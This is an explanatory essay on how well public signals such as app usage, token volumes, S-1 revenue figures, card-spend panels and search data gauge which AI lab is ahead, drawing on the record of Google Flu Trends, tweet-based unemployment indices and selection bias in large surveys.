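# How reliable online signals are for judging which AI lab is ahead

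## Competitive standing and how outsiders estimate it

An AI lab's competitive standing is its position relative to its rivals. Investors, journalists, governments and corporate buyers all want to know it, but they have mostly had to guess, because the labs publish a few flattering numbers and withhold the rest. Outsiders therefore use signals, which are quantities that anyone can look up and that stand in for something outsiders cannot see. For example, the number of forum posts about a product, or its app store ranking, might stand in for how many people pay for it. The hidden quantity is the signal's target.

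The signals disagree, sometimes badly. Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, tracks which AI labs American businesses pay. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* put Anthropic first, with 42.4% of businesses against 39.5% for OpenAI. In August 2026 the trade publication VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly used to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reported that, of the 162 companies that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic.

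That is first place in one count and a distant third in the other, but both counts may be right because they measure different things. A company can pay Anthropic for a tool its programmers like and still build its customer-service agents on OpenAI's platform.

### What "ahead" can mean

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which opened the mass market for chatbots in November 2022, and Codex, a tool for programmers. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, which is also for programmers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. Google offers its Gemini models through the Gemini app, its search engine and its cloud business. The best-known Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, release many of their models as files that anyone can download and run, so much of their use never passes through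 a company that could count it.

When people say that one of these labs is ahead, they may mean that it has the most consumer users, which app rankings and web traffic roughly track. They may instead mean that it leads among business customers, but the leader by number of customers may not be the leader by revenue. A customer count gives a firm with ten subscriptions the same weight as a firm with ten thousand, while revenue weights each customer by what it pays. These measures can differ widely. Anthropic's five largest customers, for example, brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. People may also mean that developers prefer the lab's models, which business adoption doesn't reliably show because employers often choose the model for their programmers.

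Another measure is capability, the difficulty of the tasks that a lab's best model can do. A lab's standing on this measure can depend on whether unreleased models count. In July 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was in testing and that training of Gemini 4 had begun (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Counts of users or downloads could not reflect either model at that point, because nobody outside the company could use them freely.

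Which lab's products people use most is a separate question from which lab has the most capable models. Price, habit, distribution and a good sales force all affect usage but have no direct bearing on capability.

### Users, developers and tokens

OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at its 2025 developer conference, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Between those reports, OpenAI announced more than one billion "active users", but the statement quoted by CTV News does not specify a weekly or monthly period, so the number is hard to compare with the other two.

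Google (2025) reported more than 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app for the third quarter of 2025, and Pichai reported 950 million in July 2026. PPC Land (October 2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* that the app had passed 1 billion by late October.

OpenAI has more users than the Gemini app despite the mismatch between weekly and monthly counts. Everyone who uses a product in a given week also uses it in the month around that week, so a monthly count can't be smaller than a weekly one. OpenAI must therefore have at least 1.2 billion monthly users, and the Gemini app can have at most about 1 billion weekly users. These figures don't show the size of the lead, because a monthly count includes someone who opened the app once on the same basis as someone who opens it every morning. In a 2026 post, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million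 weekly users, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, a much larger ratio than user counts alone would suggest.

Deciding which products to count is a bigger problem than matching dates. Pichai also reported more than 1 billion monthly users for AI Mode, the chatbot-style part of Google's search engine, but he didn't say how many of them also use the Gemini app. If the overlap is small, Google may reach more people with AI than OpenAI does, and which company has the most users then depends on whether someone who types a question into a search box counts as a Gemini user.

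Most users pay nothing, too. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese-language account of OpenAI's November call with investors, reports that the company had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter, about 8.5% of its weekly total. OpenAI added about 22 million paying users that quarter and about 200 million free ones. A signal that tracks free users could move a lot while the number of paying users hardly changed.

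The companies publish a different number for use by software, which reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The labs bill this use by the token, the unit of text (often a fragment of a word) that a model reads or writes. Google's customers were sending 7 billion tokens a minute through its API in the third quarter of 2025. Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave 16 billion, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier, and by July the figure was about 22 billion. OpenAI reported 6 billion a minute at its 2025 conference and more than 15 billion in the 2026 post. The two companies looked nearly level on this measure, at least until the spring of 2026.

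Token volume is a poor guide to revenue or quality. A token from a small, cheap model counts as much as one from a lab's most expensive model, and Pichai singled out the cheaper Flash models as being in heavy demand. He also described Google as "supply constrained", so its volume partly reflects how many chips it could use.

Counts of developers and businesses are even harder to compare. OpenAI said in 2025 that 4 million developers "have built" with its models, which is a cumulative total, while Google's 9 million are developers who build with its models in a given month. OpenAI's figure of more than two million businesses can't be converted into a number comparable to Google's, which is that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, use its Gemini Enterprise product.

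### Revenue and the published accounts

Audited accounts would be the best measure of a lab's commercial standing, but for a long time neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published any. In August 2026, analysts were still relying on third-party spending data because neither company disclosed its finances (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*).

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026 in its S-1, the registration statement a company must file with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In November it began trading on the Nasdaq after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI announced in June that it had submitted an S-1 confidentially, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026).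 A confidential filing stays out of public view until shortly before the sale. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). By November, OpenAI planned to list in 2027.

Of the two labs, only Anthropic has this yardstick, and its figures for 2026, which are the most widely quoted, may be unaudited. American rules require audited annual statements in an S-1 but allow unaudited ones for part of a year. The first version of the filing also lacked full statements for the third quarter, which led some commentators to suspect concealment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that 26 days was too short to prepare such statements to the required standard. Anthropic added its third-quarter revenue in an update on 10 November.

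Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.956 billion in the third quarter alone. The public has only a leaked figure for OpenAI, $10 billion for the third quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes it to an unnamed person familiar with the investor call. On the face of it, Anthropic took in 1.7 times as much as OpenAI that quarter.

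However, the two companies count sales differently. Both sell some of their AI through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which keep a cut. If a customer pays $100 through such a provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the difference and notes that both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice of method matters a good deal because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces.

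Mills also gives a way to gauge the size of the effect. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. That figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. By OpenAI's own method, the figure was $50 billion. If the same ratio held across the third quarter, which is a guess, OpenAI's $10 billion would become about $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from 70% to about 20%.

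"Annualised" figures also need some care, because they project the sales of a recent period over a full year. OpenAI's third-quarter sales multiplied by four give $40 billion. The $50 billion figure is higher, presumably because sales were rising and the projection started from a later or shorter period. Anyone following the company that autumn could therefore have seen its yearly revenue given as $40 billion, $50 billion or $70 billion, and each figure was defensible.

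Losses are even easier to misread. Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. Nolan puts the operating loss at $693 million. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to 孙.

Google's AI business is hard to measure from Alphabet's audited accounts because Gemini's results are scattered across them. In his July remarks, Pichai gave growth rates for search advertising (17%) and the cloud business (82%), but not for Gemini's revenue. The cloud figure also includes revenue from renting computers to other AI labs, so part of that growth reflects growth at Google's rivals.

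### Signals and how they go wrong

Even good accounts arrive late. Anthropic's figures for the half-year to June became public at the end of October, and OpenAI may publish none before 2027. Ramp's data for October, by contrast, were out on 11 November, in Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Accounts are also silent on developer preference and capability. That leaves plenty of room for signals, of which there are six main kinds:

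- Search engines publish how often people look up a lab or its products.
- Analysts count how often people on forums mention a lab, and whether they praise it or complain.
- Survey firms ask developers and corporate buyers what they use and what they plan to buy.
- Routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass developers' requests on to many labs' models, publish each model's share of the tokens, and download counts and traces in public code add to that picture.
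- App stores rank apps, while analytics firms estimate web traffic from a panel, a fixed group of people or devices whose behaviour they record and scale up to a population.
- Card and expense companies such as Ramp add up what their clients pay each lab.

Three kinds of error affect all of these estimates. One is selection bias, which arises when the people or firms in the sample differ from the population of interest. Ramp's index, for instance, covers American businesses, so a lab could win every large account in Europe without changing it.

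Drift is a change over time in the relation between a signal and its target. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which in the company's own tests matched its GPT-6 Astra model on a set of hard programming tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task. If a customer switched that work from Astra to Sol, its spending on the work would fall by about four fifths while the amount of work stayed the same. Because each dollar would buy about five times as much work, an analyst who estimated usage from accurate spending data would wrongly conclude that usage had collapsed.

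Manipulating a signal means deliberately changing it without changing what it is meant to measure. For example, a script that downloads a model ten thousand times raises the model's download count without adding any users.

How much these errors matter depends partly on what the signal is used for. Nowcasting means estimating the present value of a quantity before its official figure comes out. Estimating Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in October 2026 was nowcasting, because the quarter had ended but most outsiders did not know the figure. Leaks can also provide this information early, and often do it better. Mowshowitz was quoting $16.8 billion two weeks before the official figure of $16.956 billion. Forecasting means estimating a value that does not exist yet, such as revenue in the first quarter of 2027. A forecaster has to guess at everything that could still happen, including price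 cuts and the release of models that nobody outside the labs has tried, so a signal that works well for nowcasting may be close to useless for forecasting.

In both cases the signal has to beat a baseline, a simple forecast made without it, such as the last known value. The published growth rates imply that second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion for Anthropic and $6.7 billion for OpenAI. Repeating those values for the third quarter would have fallen roughly a third short for both companies. Repeating the previous quarter's growth would have put Anthropic at about $28 billion, far too high, and OpenAI at under $8 billion, too low. But competitive standing is relative, and Anthropic's revenue was about 1.7 times OpenAI's in both quarters. Assuming that the ratio would stay the same would have given an almost exactly right forecast without any signals.

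## What search data did for tracking flu and jobs

Long before anyone tried to rank AI labs by online signals, researchers tried to measure flu and unemployment from searches and tweets. Their work shows how hard it is to be more accurate than simply repeating an earlier official figure. They also had official figures to check their estimates against. For flu, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, reports every week what share of doctor visits involve flu-like symptoms. Anyone could compare a search-based estimate with that share a week or two later, and do so hundreds of times. Nobody publishes an official weekly figure for Anthropic's revenue, so a bad signal for it can go unnoticed for months.

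### How Google built its flu model

The CDC's flu report comes out one to two weeks after the week it describes. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, aimed to supply the same number within about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They counted how often people made each of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States in each week from 2003 to 2008. They then divided each count by the total number of searches made in the same place that week, so that growth in Google use would not look like an epidemic.

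They then tested every query separately against the CDC's figures for nine regions. Each region supplied 128 weeks, or 1,152 data points in all, and testing 50 million queries in nine regions meant fitting 450 million small models. A program ranked the queries by how well they matched the CDC's figures across the regions. The team added up queries from the top of the list and found that the total tracked flu best, on data held back from the fitting, when it contained the top 45. The final model was one line:

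logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches made up of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and using it keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. The model used only two fitted numbers, β₀ and β₁, to estimate P from Q.

The team tested the model on 42 later weeks in each region. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 would mean that the two series rose and fell exactly together.

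The ranked list already showed that a query could track flu without being about it. Queries about high school basketball appeared in the top 100, and 19 of the 55 queries ranked just below the cutoff were unrelated to flu. Adding the 81st, "oscar nominations", made the model much worse. Americans search for basketball and the Oscars in winter, which is also when they catch flu. With 50 million candidates and 1,152 points to match, some queries were bound to fit by coincidence. The points also held less information than one might expect from so many, because they came from only four flu seasons and excluded the summers.

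Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". They also criticised its developers for weeding out odd search terms ad hoc. By Ginsberg's account, nobody removed any by hand, and basketball was left out because it ranked below the 45 terms kept. But subtler coincidences could still have ranked among those 45.

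### Two failures in four years

In spring 2009, a new flu strain, H1N1, reached the United States outside the usual season. The CDC recorded a rise in flu-like illness above its normal level during that first wave, and Google Flu Trends registered about 3% of that rise, according to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013).

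*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the model's correlation with the CDC's figures fell to 0.29 between March and August 2009. Almost half of the search volume in the model came from queries about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, or their symptoms. Those searches fell behind the number of cases, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking it. The team, from Google and the CDC, thought that the season, the nature of the illness and changes in how people sought care might all have contributed.

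Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new version used about 160 queries, most of them more directly about flu, and its correlation for the spring wave was 0.95. This is weaker evidence of accuracy because Google had fitted the new version to data from the same wave. Google also replaced its published history with the new estimates, so anyone who downloaded the series afterwards would have seen data suggesting that the system had caught the pandemic at the time.

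The new version then erred in the other direction, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, according to Lazer and colleagues. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it put flu-like illness at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 6.1%. It also placed the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

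Olson and colleagues calculated that Flu Trends overstated excess illness in the 2012–13 season by a factor of 2.7, yet accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's figures. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so a high correlation would not have revealed most of this error. A signal for the number of people who use Claude could likewise follow every rise and fall and still be wrong by a factor of two or three.

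Olson's team also compared how well each version fitted past data with how well it worked live. The original model explained 91% of the variation in national figures during the years Google used to build it, and 64% afterwards. In the Mid-Atlantic states, the share fell from 79% to 27%. For the 2009 version, it fell from 94% to 73% nationally. Fit to past data, the main evidence given for most published signals, was therefore a poor guide to live performance.

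### Why old data beat new searches

Lazer and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a forecast based on the CDC's own earlier reports, adjusted for the time of year. The mean absolute error, the average size of a miss in either direction, was 0.486 for Flu Trends and 0.311 for the CDC-based forecast. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google's latest figures.

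A third model combined the two sources and had the lowest error, 0.232. Combining them helped because Google's errors had a pattern. If Flu Trends was too high last week, it was probably too high this week, and the size of the error also depended on the season. The model could therefore use the official data to correct the level of Google's estimate and the searches to pick up more recent changes. For example, if Google's estimate two weeks ago was 8%, the CDC has since reported 5% for that week, and Google's estimate is now 9%, a model that corrects for the earlier error will give an estimate nearer 6%.

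Adding search data to the official data cut the error by about a quarter, which is useful. But Google had presented its system as an estimate that could be used by itself until the CDC's figures arrived, and when used that way, it was less accurate than the official data alone.

### When the platform changes, and when people game it

The usual explanation for the overestimates was that news coverage of a bad flu season sent healthy people to Google. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this in 2009. Lazer's team replied that one season's panic could not explain two years of overestimates. They added that the 2009 version had withstood earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu, but this is a weaker point, because those scares fell largely within the years Google had used to fit that version.

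They suspected instead that changes to Google's search engine had caused the errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches to its users. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as fever and cough now returned possible diagnoses. A person who looked up flu might accept a suggestion to look up flu treatments, adding a second flu-related search that didn't reflect any more illness. Searches for treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, closely tracked Flu Trends' errors, and the run of overestimates began two months after the first change. But this evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the queries in its model, so outsiders could not check whether they included the affected searches.

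Lazer and colleagues called it a "blue team" problem when a company changes its platform for commercial reasons and so changes the data that researchers draw from it. The company may not intend this effect or even know about it. Google announced 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone.

A "red team" problem occurs when the people under observation try to manipulate the measure. Lazer's team saw no sign of this in the flu data, presumably because nobody gains much by faking an epidemic. On Twitter, however, political campaigns and companies had tried to make their candidates and products trend because they knew journalists were watching. Manipulation also becomes more tempting as a measure gets better. AI labs and their investors have far more to gain from a high ranking than anyone did from a flu estimate, so the risk of manipulation is probably greater for lab rankings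 than the flu record suggests.

### Counting tweets about lost jobs

Unemployment offers a similar test, because the American government counts new claims for unemployment insurance every week. In *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows* (2014), Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues searched 19.3 billion tweets, roughly a tenth of all tweets from July 2011 to early November 2013, for phrases such as "lost my job" and "laid off". About 2.4 million matched.

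The team had first looked, much as Google did, for phrases that correlated with unemployment, but none of the 100 best matches had any plausible connection with it. So they chose phrases from their own knowledge and inspected the tweets that matched. They dropped "let go" because people used it in too many other senses, and "lost work" because it mostly matched tweets about computer crashes. The number of tweets mentioning unemployment rose by about a third in weeks when the government released its monthly jobs report. The team subtracted that effect, since people commenting on an official statistic provide no new evidence about jobs.

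The researchers combined ten phrase counts into one index and re-estimated its relation to the official claims every week. They tested it against a demanding baseline, the median forecast of about 50 economists whom Bloomberg surveys before each release. The index explained about 15% of the variance in the economists' errors when the team used the first published claims, and 19% when it used the revised figures. This gain is real but modest, because removing 15% to 19% of the variance shrinks the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, by only 8% to 10%.

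In September 2013 the index may have been more accurate than the unemployment claims figures it was meant to track. Reported claims fell sharply, but much of the fall came from California, where a computer update had delayed processing. The index showed no such drop.

In 2019, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues reported in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* that the index and the claims had begun to diverge in mid-2014 and had not come back together, despite weekly re-estimation. One possible reason is that re-estimation could change only how the index as a whole translated into claims. The list of phrases stayed the same, and their weights depended on how the phrases moved with one another, so the model could not detect that a particular phrase had stopped tracking job losses.

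Conrad's team examined a related claim more closely, that the tone of tweets containing the word "jobs" follows consumer confidence. Another group had reported correlations of 0.79 and 0.64 with two confidence surveys for 2008 and 2009. Conrad's team reproduced the match with one of the surveys, but it held only until 2011 and disappeared in the data for 2012 to 2014. Removing tweets about Steve Jobs and other irrelevant topics did not bring it back, and neither did newer ways of scoring tone. The original result had also depended on convenient choices, since it was strongest when the other group assumed that tweets ran 20 days ahead of one survey but 50 days ahead of the other. Conrad's team concluded that it had no evidence that the match had ever been more than chance.

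The possibility of a chance match is more troubling than drift. In both cases a good fit is followed by a bad one, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether the relation changed or never existed. Chance matches are especially common between series that trend, because any two rising series will correlate. The revenues of the leading AI labs have risen steeply, and so have mentions of AI almost everywhere, so a high correlation between them would be weak evidence that mentions track revenue.

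Better software has since revived the idea. Science 2.0's *Social media is a faster source for unemployment data than government* describes a study, published in 2025, of 31.5 million Twitter users who posted between 2020 and 2022. The researchers trained a language model to recognise posts by people who had lost their jobs, including posts with slang and misspellings. It found nearly three times as many as fixed rules had. The researchers also adjusted for differences between Twitter users and the general population. The resulting forecasts of unemployment claims were more accurate than the average of professional forecasts.

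However, the study covered a period that favored its method. Shortly after the Covid pandemic began, new claims jumped from about 278,000 to nearly six million in two weeks, and during such a shock last week's figure is close to useless as a forecast. The data also end in 2022, so the study doesn't show whether the model would still work after Twitter became X, or under the kind of divergence that made the earlier index fail.

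### How much search adds to a baseline

*What Can Search Predict?* (Goel, 2009) argues that a forecast's accuracy means little until someone compares it with what a simple rule would achieve. In Cold Bay, Alaska, for example, only about ten days a year are sunny, so a forecaster who always says "cloudy" will be right about 97% of the time.

Goel and four colleagues at Yahoo applied that test to films, video games and songs. They used search volume to forecast opening-weekend box-office revenue, first-month game sales and positions in the Billboard music chart. Search volume predicted all three when used alone, but models built from other public data often did better, and adding searches to those models usually improved them modestly. Lazer and colleagues recount that Goel's team reached a similar conclusion about flu in their 2010 paper. They found that Google's estimates, before the long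 run of overestimates began, were not much better than a simple projection from the CDC's latest available figures.

Goel did not dismiss search data, which are cheap, immediate and available for almost any subject. They can help when a good baseline is hard to build. An AI product in its first month has no sales history to project forward, so searches may be more useful for judging it than for judging a company whose sales last quarter are known.

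The economists Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian, both at Google, had built the comparison into their method. For monthly car sales, their model took this form:

sales(t) = α + β₁ × sales(t − 1) + β₂ × sales(t − 12) + β₃ × SUV searches + β₄ × insurance searches + ε

Here t is the current month. The first two sales terms, for last month and the same month a year earlier, are the baseline that the search terms have to improve on. According to Schultz, models of this kind did 5% to 20% better with search data than without. In *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Choi and Varian accepted Goel's point that searches often help but may not do so dramatically.

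Even the discredited Google Flu Trends estimates were useful when combined with past flu levels. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) added them to a model based on those levels and kept updating the weight given to each. For weeks the model had not been fitted to, this cut the error by between 16.0% and 52.7% compared with using past flu levels alone, depending on how much recent history the model learned from.

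Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) rebuilt the flu model from individual queries in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. ARGO stands for "autoregression with Google search data", and an autoregression predicts a series from its own past values. Each week, the model refits to the previous two years of data. It uses past CDC figures, including those from six months and a year before, and 100 candidate queries. A penalty on the query weights pushes most of them to zero, leaving only about 14 queries in an average week. If people stop searching for pneumonia when they have flu, that query can drop out.

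The table below gives each method's error as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's CDC figure. A value below 1 means the method beat that baseline. The measure is root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.216 | 0.773 | 4.451 | 0.700 |
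| Last three weeks of CDC figures | 0.957 | 0.813 | 1.191 | 0.928 |
| Flu Trends plus those three weeks | 0.912 | 0.580 | 1.279 | 0.906 |
| ARGO | 0.608 | 0.640 | 0.687 | 0.438 |

Flu Trends' respectable score for 2009 reflects hindsight, because the figures come from a version that Google fitted after the pandemic had begun. In 2014–15, after several revisions, Flu Trends was beating the baseline again, shortly before Google closed the service in 2015. Google's own flu team had by then moved in the same direction as its critics. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) added past flu levels to a model that had relied on queries alone.

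Repeating last week's figure, which requires no search data, also gave a correlation of 0.961 with the true values over the whole period. That is nearly as high as the 0.97 that had made Flu Trends look promising.

ARGO's results come from a retrospective test, and its designers already knew how Flu Trends had failed. But they limited the CDC data in each estimate to reports from earlier weeks, and they got nearly the same results with the unrevised reports available at the time. The model underestimated flu when the 2009 pandemic began and missed the 2012–13 peak by a week, but it corrected itself quickly because new CDC figures kept arriving.

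### Conditions for a signal that lasts

Frequent recalibration explains much of why ARGO stayed accurate for six years. The job-loss index shows that recalibration isn't enough if the model can adjust only one overall relation and can't drop the parts that have failed. Recalibration also requires frequent, trusted data on what is being predicted. Flu forecasters got such data every week. For AI labs, the nearest equivalent is Anthropic's quarterly revenue, which would give an analyst 16 data points in four years. Ramp's monthly figures would provide more, but a signal tuned to them would inherit any bias in Ramp's sample.

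The baseline has to include everything a forecaster could know for free on the day. For flu, that meant the latest CDC report and the season. For AI revenue, it means at least the last known figures and the ratio between the companies. A signal that correlates well with Anthropic's revenue but hasn't been tested against this baseline is as unproven as Flu Trends was in 2009, when it hadn't been tested against the flu baseline.

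A stable source may be the hardest condition to meet. Yang and colleagues downloaded the same queries from Google Trends, Google's public record of search interest, on 25 days in April 2015, and the numbers for past weeks kept changing. Researchers can detect changes in how people search by observing them directly. *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* describes a study that drew on a panel of about 20,000 people, recorded what they searched for and asked whether they had had flu symptoms. Researchers could then see what sick people typed instead of inferring it from a correlation. Search habits may change as Google rebuilds its search engine around AI Mode. If searches for "Claude" fell next year, people might be losing interest in Claude, or they might be asking a chatbot about it instead.

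## Why a very large sample can still be wrong

Google Flu Trends drew on a huge volume of searches and was still less accurate than three-week-old CDC figures. A large sample protects against chance errors but gives little protection against selection bias. For example, a random sample of 100 firms might happen to contain too many Claude customers, which almost certainly won't happen with 100,000.

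### The three parts of an error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of three factors:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between whether a member is in the sample and that member's answer. If firms that buy from Anthropic are more likely than others to be in a panel, ρ is positive and the panel overstates Anthropic's share.

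The middle factor depends on f, the fraction of the population in the sample. It is about 10 when the sample covers 1% of the population, 1 when it covers half, and 0.1 when it covers 99%. A sample of 250,000 is therefore large for a population of 6 million firms but small for one of 250 million adults. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) warns against assuming that a big sample is nearly as safe as one that covers 99% of the population, which can hardly go wrong.

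The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the population's answers, which measures how much they differ. For a yes-or-no question, it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share for whom the answer is yes. It is zero when everyone has the same answer, in which case one observation is enough, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the population splits evenly.

The formula is exact no matter how the sample was collected, because it is only another way of writing the error. But it holds only if the recorded answers are true.

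In a random sample, only chance can link being observed to the answer, so ρ is typically no bigger than about 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For 6 million firms, that is 0.0004. A poll of 1,000 people can work for a country of any size because a larger population raises the middle factor but lowers ρ enough to offset this. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as N grows. If it stays the same, the error grows with √N relative to the error of a random sample of the same size.

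Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample with the same expected squared error. It is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². For a large survey before the 2016 American election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for Trump voters. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

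### A panel of 70,000 firms

Suppose a company can see what 70,000 firms buy, out of 6 million in the country, and that 40% of all 6 million buy from a certain lab. Suppose also that ρ is 0.02. The panel covers about 1.2% of firms, which makes the middle factor about 9.2, and σ is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. The error is then

0.02 × 9.2 × 0.49 ≈ 0.09

The panel would put the lab's share at 49% when the true share is 40%. The usual margin of error, which allows only for chance, would be less than 0.4 percentage points either way. The panel's effective sample size would be about 30 firms, meaning that a random sample of about 30 firms would be just as accurate.

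Even a correlation of 0.02 means here that the panel includes 1.43% of buyers and 0.99% of other firms, so a buyer is 44% more likely to be in it. A panel that favoured young technology companies could easily be that lopsided. The correlation ρ can reach at most about 0.13 in this example, when every firm in the panel is a buyer.

The value of 0.02 for ρ is an assumption. The panel contains only firms that the company observes, so the panel alone can't show how those firms differ from the rest. An analyst can calculate ρ only after learning the true share from another source. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed value.

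| Assumed ρ | How much likelier buyers are to be in the panel | Panel's estimate (true share 40%) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 4% | 40.9% | about 2,950 |
| 0.005 | 10% | 42.3% | about 470 |
| 0.02 | 44% | 49.0% | about 30 |

Even in the mildest case, the error is more than twice the stated margin. Doubling the panel wouldn't help if the company recruited firms in the same way. Buyers would still be 44% more likely to be in it, and the estimate would still be 49%, but the margin of error would shrink to less than 0.3 points. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the big data paradox.

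A large sample can be more accurate than a small survey when it covers most of the population. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a survey that approaches 1% of it and gets answers from 60% of those. The records would be more accurate unless their ρ, the correlation between being in the data and the value being measured, was about 26 times the survey's. A lab's own accounts cover 100% of its customers.

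### Two vaccine surveys

In early 2021, two very large surveys were asking Americans whether they had been vaccinated against Covid, and the CDC was publishing a count of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared the surveys with that count. One survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, received about 250,000 responses a week. The other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, received about 75,000 per round.

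By mid-May, the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse overstated it by 14. Even if the CDC's count was off by 5%, the gaps would still be at least 14 and 11 points. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10.

The survey also ran in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found an average error of 37 points, compared with 12 in the United States. The 25,000 Indian responses a week were as accurate as a random sample of about two people. The Indian ρ was about half the American one, but the middle factor was more than six times as big because those 25,000 responses came from a much larger population.

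Selection may not explain all of the American error. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, noted in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that it asked people directly whether they had received a vaccine. The Axios–Ipsos poll asked whether respondents knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have" as one of several answers. Some unvaccinated people may have found the direct question harder to answer honestly. Reinhart and Tibshirani acknowledge that this is speculation, but false answers would inflate any ρ calculated from the total error.

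### Biased levels and sound trends

Reinhart and Tibshirani accepted that their survey overstated vaccination. They replied that they had designed it to detect changes, and that a steady bias disappears when one reading is subtracted from another. A survey that is nine points too high in both June and July will still measure the change between the two months correctly.

The vaccine data partly support this. Yang and Dempsey's team found that the American survey's median error was 12.8 points for the level of vaccination but only 0.7 points for the weekly change. The effective sample size was 15 for the level and 10,113 for the change. That comparison makes the survey look slightly better than it is, because random samples are also bad at measuring small changes. The true rate was rising by about 3.5 points a week, so an error of 0.7 points is about a fifth of the change.

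The weekly errors were also mostly in the same direction, so they added up. Between early February and mid-May, the official rate rose by 46 points and the survey's estimate by 56.

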